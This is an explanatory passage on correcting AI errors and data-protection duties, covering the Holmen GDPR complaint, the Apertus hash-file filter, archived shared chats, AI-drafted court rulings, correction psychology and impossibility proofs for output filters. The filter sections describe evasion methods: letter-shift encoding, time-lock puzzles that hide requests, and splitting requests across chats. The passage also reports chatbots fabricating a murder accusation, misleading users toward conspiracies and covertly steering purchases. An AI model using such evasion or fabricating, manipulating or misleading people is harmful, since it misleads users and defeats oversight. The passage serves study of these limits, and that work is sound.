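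A general filter that masks every name would make a chatbot useless for questions about politicians. Detectors also miss some names, especially rare ones. A service that often discusses public figures may therefore need narrower rules for addresses, phone numbers and diagnoses.

The guidance ends with the grounds for refusing a request, apart from being unable to identify the person:

- the request is clearly unfounded or excessive;
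- the organisation that received it does not control the data;
- French or EU law excludes the right in question;
- the organisation uses the data for scientific, historical or statistical purposes, and granting the request would make that work impossible or seriously impede it.

An organisation that may rely on one of these grounds has to tell people about the restriction when it informs them how it uses their data. If it later refuses a request, it has to explain why.

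### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, who has never faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill the third. In this account, the boys had died in a pond in December 2020 and he had received a 21-year prison sentence. The reply did correctly give his home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to a real gap between his sons.

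Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. On 20 March 2025, the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. In the complaint, noyb (2025) alleged that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The organisation asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

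By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the story. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) argues that this is not enough because the false information may still be in the model. It holds that the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as well as to data it shows to users, so hiding a false statement does not erase it. It also rejects the defence that ChatGPT warns users about possible mistakes, arguing that a company cannot avoid a legal duty by announcing that it may not meet it.

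In an earlier case, noyb complained in April 2024 about a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it for certain prompts. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish authority in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that the European Data Protection Board agrees with the complainants on the general point that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the law.

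The Holmen case is harder to resolve than the date-of-birth case. The murder story was probably never in the training data, so there may be no passage to delete, and retraining on the same data would not reliably prevent a similar invention. To fine-tune the model to answer accurately about Holmen, OpenAI would have to train it on facts about a private person. Training it to say that it has no reliable information about him would avoid this, but might not work for every wording of the question. A web search only changes the model's input, so the story could return when search is off. A tester could check for this by turning search off and asking about Holmen and about made-up Norwegians.

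Under the Hamburg approach, OpenAI would have to correct what ChatGPT tells users, and reliably stopping the false statement could be enough. The Board's approach would first require an authority to establish whether the weights contain data about Holmen. The real details in the reply suggest that the weights might contain such data, but common facts, such as a home town that is a large city, could also be right by chance.

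No authority has decided the case. noyb filed the complaint with the Norwegian authority and named OpenAI's American company as the respondent, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office mainly handled sales and had no real power over the model. The Irish authority has nevertheless become the lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, and its latest entry was dated 30 June 2025.

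### The Apertus hash file

OpenAI can add a filter to ChatGPT because it runs the service. The developers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, publish its weights, so anyone can run a copy outside their control. They have therefore designed a way to pass deletion requests on to deployers.

*Apertus*, a thread on an open-source software forum, quotes the use policy of the Apertus language model. The developers regularly provide a file of hash values that reflects the deletion requests they have received. Deployers can use the file as an output filter to remove personal data from replies, and the policy strongly advises them to download and apply it every six months. The policy also makes each deployer responsible under data protection law for the personal data it processes.

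Developers can use the file to send a request to deployers they don't know about, without publishing the person's name in readable form. The file also follows CNIL's advice to give deployers the means to protect people's data. But it is a list of individual requests, and hashes match only exact text. Suppose the file contains the hash of "amina warsame". A deployer's filter converts each pair of neighbouring words to lower case, removes punctuation, hashes the pair and checks whether the hash is in the file.

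| Text in the reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Amina Warsame owes £900 | Match |
| Amina B. Warsame owes £900 | Missed, because the initial separates the names |
| Ms Warsame owes £900 | Missed, because the first name is absent |
| Amina Warsames Mietrückstand (German for "Amina Warsame's rent arrears") | Missed, because German adds an "s" to the name |
| The tenant at number 12 owes £900 | Missed, because there is no name |
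| "Yes", when the user asks whether Amina owes rent | Missed, because there is no name |
| A different Amina Warsame won a chess tournament | Match, but a false alarm |

Adding hashes for more spellings would catch some of these cases. Listing "warsame" alone would catch "Ms Warsame", but it would also block mentions of everyone else with that surname. The developers and the deployer also have to prepare text the same way. If one of them removes accents and the other does not, the filter will miss every name that contains an accent.

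The hashes also offer limited secrecy. A public file cannot rely on a secret key, because every deployer would need the key to use the filter. Anyone with the file could therefore test guesses at the names in it. Swiss phone numbers have nine digits after the initial zero, so there are at most a billion possibilities. With a fast hash function, a modern graphics card could test them all in seconds. A slower function would slow down both the guessing and the filter. A successful guess would show that someone had asked for the deletion of that name or number, which is the risk CNIL associates with lists.

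Timing is another weakness. If a deployer downloads the file on 1 January and the developers add Amina's request the next day, the deployer may keep disclosing her data until July. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond, and at most three. Deployers could check for updates every day, since looking up hashes takes little computation, but the policy only advises them to use the file.

Some deployers may never hear of it. One participant in the forum thread pointed out that the model's open licence lets people redistribute it, and that recipients do not have to accept the use policy. Amina would then have to find each deployer and send it a separate request.

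The file also covers only requests sent to the developers. It does not cover records that a deployer places in the model's input, which Apertus often disclosed in the tests described earlier. A person who wants those records removed has to ask the deployer.

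## What a correction cannot undo

A developer can retrain a model and a deployer can delete a document, but neither can take back a reply that someone has already read. Suppose the housing association's assistant correctly tells a neighbour that Amina Warsame owes £900, but falsely adds that she faces eviction. The further the reply spreads before staff learn of it, the less the association can recall.

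| Where the reply is | What someone can still recall | Who can do it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen, unread | The whole reply | The association | Within seconds |
| In the neighbour's memory | Nothing, though a notice can correct the false part | The association, if it knows who read the reply | Once staff find the fault |
| In a screenshot or forwarded message | Copies whose holders agree to delete them | Each holder | No set time |
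| Behind a decision, such as a refusal of credit | The decision, but perhaps not its consequences | Whoever made it | Often days or weeks |
| In another program | Actions still waiting, and stored records | Whoever runs the program | Seconds, before the program acts |
| On a public web page | The page | Its publisher | Minutes, once the publisher decides |
| In search results | The link and preview | The search engine | About a day in one case |
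| In a web archive | The archived copy | The archive | No set time |
| In training data | The text, but not its effect on existing models | The developer | With the next model |

The false claim and the disclosure in the reply also need different remedies. A notice can correct the claim that Amina faces eviction, but it cannot make the neighbour forget the debt, and careless wording would disclose it again.

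### Shared chats that stayed in archives

In 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box that let search engines list it. Some of these conversations contained CVs, business plans and personal confessions with real names. OpenAI removed the option that summer (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). OpenAI called it a short-lived experiment and admitted that the feature had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

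Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025) reports that OpenAI added a "noindex" tag to the pages, which tells search engines not to list them, and asked Google to remove those it had already listed. In *ChatGPT Chats Are Being Indexed by Google* (2025), Kravcenko reports that the chats disappeared from Google's results within 24 hours. But Google's removal tool does not affect other search engines, so the chats may have stayed in their results for longer.

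The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, had collected many of the chats before OpenAI acted. According to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index, but 110,000 were still available in the archive. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* later reported a larger collection from several companies' chatbots. OpenAI could change its own pages and send requests to Google, but only the archive could delete its copies.

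A user who deletes a shared link has even less control. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* warns that search engines may keep showing the conversation for a while. A person named in the chat may not have the link at all, and would then have to find each copy and persuade whoever holds it to delete it.

### Two court rulings and a consultancy report

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. An intern had used ChatGPT without permission for the legal research behind the ruling. The ruling misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and contained invented quotations, including two attributed to the defendants. Their lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals had the ruling removed from the public court record the next day. He issued a replacement on 19 August,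 again refusing to dismiss the lawsuit.

The faulty ruling was removed in one day, but it had already been public for three weeks. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had cited it to support their own case. After their opponents pointed out some of the errors, they said they would withdraw the citation. The CorMedix defendants had also attached the ruling to their letter of complaint, which put another copy in the court's files.

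Neals (2025) explained that he had removed the ruling so that nobody would rely on it, including people representing themselves. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether the judge would restore it to preserve a transparent history. Grassley (2025) also complained that the replacement did not mention the withdrawn version, although Neals pointed to a footnote that did. A public copy clearly marked "withdrawn" could have preserved the history while warning people not to rely on the ruling. A marked copy would not work for Amina's arrears, because it would still disclose them.

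In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced a faulty order three days after issuing it. A law clerk had drafted the order with the AI tool Perplexity. Wingate (2025) notes that the original still exists as an exhibit attached to a motion. A fast correction can reduce the number of people who rely on an error without removing every copy.

Errors can last much longer when nobody has a strong reason to check them. The consultancy KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents in October 2025 and had withdrawn it by mid-June 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, had said the report's claims about them were wrong. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI. Anyone who downloaded the report in those eight months may still have it and not know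 that KPMG withdrew it.

### Errors that return as input

Published errors can also reach other models. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote short articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. After two rounds, the experiment split into one branch where the models' input included their own previous articles and another where it included outside material of the same length instead. By the fifth round, complete false claims were 7.29 percentage points more common in the branch that reused articles, averaged over 12 facts, but explicit endorsement of those claims was 8.33 points less common.

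The models therefore tended to repeat a false claim without stating it as fact. In Amina's case, "she faces eviction" might become "some residents say she faces eviction". The next writer still gets the same false claim, even though the wording sounds more careful.

Liu then replaced the false details in earlier articles with vaguer wording. Later articles mostly repeated the errors as before, probably because the false accounts were still present elsewhere in the input. False accounts outnumbered true ones three to one in the input that kept arriving, which may be an unusually high ratio. But the result suggests that a publisher who corrects one page may achieve little while other pages still contain the error.

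### Downloaded weights

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can replace the model for everyone. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the weights from its website and publish a repaired version, but it has no technical means of changing or deleting the copies people already have. Users may also have fine-tuned or compressed their copies and passed them on under other names.

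A licence can require people to update, but this works only if the developer knows who they are and can enforce the licence. The Apertus hash file has the same weakness. Some users will have good reasons not to switch to a repaired model, such as having to test it with their own software.

Developers of open models therefore need to do more before release. Removing private text before training protects every later copy, whereas an output filter protects only the services that keep it switched on. Unlearning is less dependable here because it can leave traces. Developers can also offer the model through their own service first and publish the weights only after studying how people use it.

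### Agents and the time left for a check

When an assistant only drafts text, the person who reads the draft may catch a mistake before sending it, but an agent may send the text immediately. Suppose an agent emails arrears reminders to 600 tenants, one every two seconds, and an employee notices after five minutes that the names and debts do not match. By then, 150 tenants have received someone else's details. If an employee had spent a minute checking each draft, at most five emails would have gone out in that time.

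A delay can restore some of this protection. If the association holds all outgoing emails for ten minutes, the employee can cancel the 150 messages before any are sent. A delay suits reminders better than an urgent report of a gas leak, so the association has to set the delay separately for each type of action. It can let the agent book a plumber at once, since staff can cancel the booking, but require approval for letters that contain personal data.

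Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a mathematical argument for checking actions in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. A monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. For example, it could block every email to an address not on the association's list. It could not tell from the address alone whether the email insults the tenant or discloses a neighbour's debt.

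### What readers believe after a correction

If the neighbour has already read that Amina faces eviction, the association can write to say this is false. Psychologists have studied such corrections for decades, often with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and some later read that this was wrong. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the usual result: the correction reduces people's reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of people who never read about it. This "continued influence effect" can occur even in people who remember the correction.

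Corrections rarely strengthen the false beliefs they target, according to research summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025). But their measured effect can shrink with time. In an experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections accounted for 49% of the variation in people's reliance on false claims in an immediate test and 7% in a delayed one. These figures exclude variation due to the experiment's other factors. The influence of the false claims also fell, from 43% to 15%, so people did not simply return to their old beliefs.

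The type of falsehood matters too. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that negative claims kept some influence after a correction, while positive ones did not. The corrections reduced the influence of both by about the same amount, but the negative claims had more to begin with. A correction may therefore not fully undo the harm to Amina, or to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer.

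Even a warning given in advance may not be enough. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of an official admitting to a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 when they knew beforehand that the video was fake. It was −0.29 for people who watched a version with the confession obscured. The warning thus removed about 63% of the video's effect:

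(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

The groups in this comparison had only 34 to 48 people each. The official was also fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story.

Evidence from chatbots is more encouraging for factual claims. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. After the model told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

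This correction had unusual advantages. Everyone received it immediately, from a system that had access to the exact false claims they had read. A deployer may need weeks to find a fault, and many users will not open a letter about it, let alone have a second conversation.

General warnings seem to work less well. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026) tested 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The opinions of those who used it moved towards that side. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people before or after the task, "and nothing helped". The result may differ from that of the conspiracy experiment partly because opinions have no single correct answer that a rebuttal could supply.

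People may also stand by choices a chatbot influenced. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots steer people towards sponsored books. Before the researchers revealed this, 30% to 39% of participants in each group preferred their chosen book to a $1 bonus. Afterwards, the share fell by only about five points in the groups the chatbots had actively persuaded. Some participants may have kept the book because they liked it, so the result does not show that people would keep a choice based on a false medical or legal claim.

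People who have used a biased model may stay biased after it is corrected. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images with the help of a biased AI, then made the same kind of errors without it. A manager who used a recruitment assistant that undervalued applicants like Fatima for a year might keep undervaluing them after the developer fixes it. The association should therefore tell its recruiters what the fault was and review their recent decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings can reduce this carry-over.

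### What filters cannot guarantee

Recall would matter less if an output filter could stop every harmful reply. Several mathematical results show that no filter can guarantee this in general, but they depend on assumptions that do not hold for many services.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first argues that no filter can correctly judge all the code a model might write. This follows from a classic theorem, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones, but recognising malicious software is difficult in practice too.

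Their second result covers replies of limited length. Suppose a user asks the model to move each letter three places along the alphabet. "Amina owes £900" becomes "Dplqd rzhv £900", which discloses the debt to anyone who knows the code. With a suitable code, any forbidden text could become any permitted text of the same length. If the filter must treat coded text like the original, and has no information about which codes the user can reverse, it has to allow everything or block everything.

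This assumes the model can apply any such code and the user might know how to reverse it. Glukhov and colleagues also describe users who obtain harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. They recommend security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A service can also restrict the model to approved replies, which would suit a menu of repair appointments but not an open conversation.

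Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to show limits on filtering prompts and replies in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. If a prompt hides a harmful request inside one, a powerful model can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They also proved that there can be models and definitions of harm for which no efficient filter on replies works, even if it runs for longer than the model.

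The proofs assume that such puzzles are secure. They show that such models can exist, not that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main result are contrived, but note that attacks on cryptographic systems have often begun as contrived examples. They conclude that filters outside the model are not enough, which does not rule out methods that use its weights or activations.

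Amer and colleagues show more generally that if a model can produce every possible finite text, a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. "Never print a number from this list" meets that condition if the rule specifies the exact forms of the number, but "Never print a false statement" does not. Because real replies have a maximum length, perfect filtering is possible in principle, though it may take an absurd amount of computing resources. The proofs also set no minimum for a filter's average error rate, so a filter for an undecidable rule can still be very accurate in ordinary use.

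In experiments with hostile prompts, Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that harmful outputs became less common as filters used more computation, but the rate levelled off above zero. The neighbour who received Amina's details may only have asked an ordinary question, and filters can prevent such accidents far better than they can stop someone using codes.

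### Prevention or fast correction

Preventing leaks and repairing faults quickly can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a fault would expose 20 people's details a day. Without a filter, a repair after three days leaves 60 people exposed. A filter that catches 90% of the leaks reduces the rate to two people a day, so it would take 30 days to expose 60. With both the filter and the three-day repair, six people are exposed.

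The calculation counts every exposure equally, but some are much easier to put right. If the assistant gives a tenant the wrong rent, the association can correct the figure and refund any overpayment. If it gives a woman's new address to her violent former partner, she may have to move again, however quickly staff fix the fault. The case for prevention is strongest for harms like the second, for actions by agents and for models with published weights.

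The experiments by Costello and colleagues allow a rough comparison for false beliefs. Standard GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points, and the immediate correction lowered it by 15.4. In another study, an instruction to use only accurate arguments limited the rise to 4.55 points. If a correction reaches a share *f* of readers and the rest keep their new belief, the average rise that remains is

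11.9 − 15.4 × *f*

This falls to 4.55 when *f* is about 48%, so a correction would have to reach almost half of the readers, immediately and in full, to match the effect of one added instruction. The share would be higher if corrections work less well after a delay. These models were instructed to persuade, so the figures may differ for accidental errors.

Prevention also does harm, some of it irreversible. If the association blocks every reply that mentions arrears, a tenant might miss the deadline for a repayment plan and lose her home. Amer and colleagues make the same point about filters that withhold warnings or remedies. Nobody may notice such a loss, because the reply is logged as blocked, not harmful. Prevention also depends on foreseeing the fault, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

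The association can therefore use different controls for different tasks. Because it could not undo a leak, it can keep other tenants' files out of the assistant's input and require approval before an agent sends personal data. For general questions about rent and repairs, it can let the assistant answer more freely, keep a record of who received each answer, and send a specific correction as soon as staff find an error.
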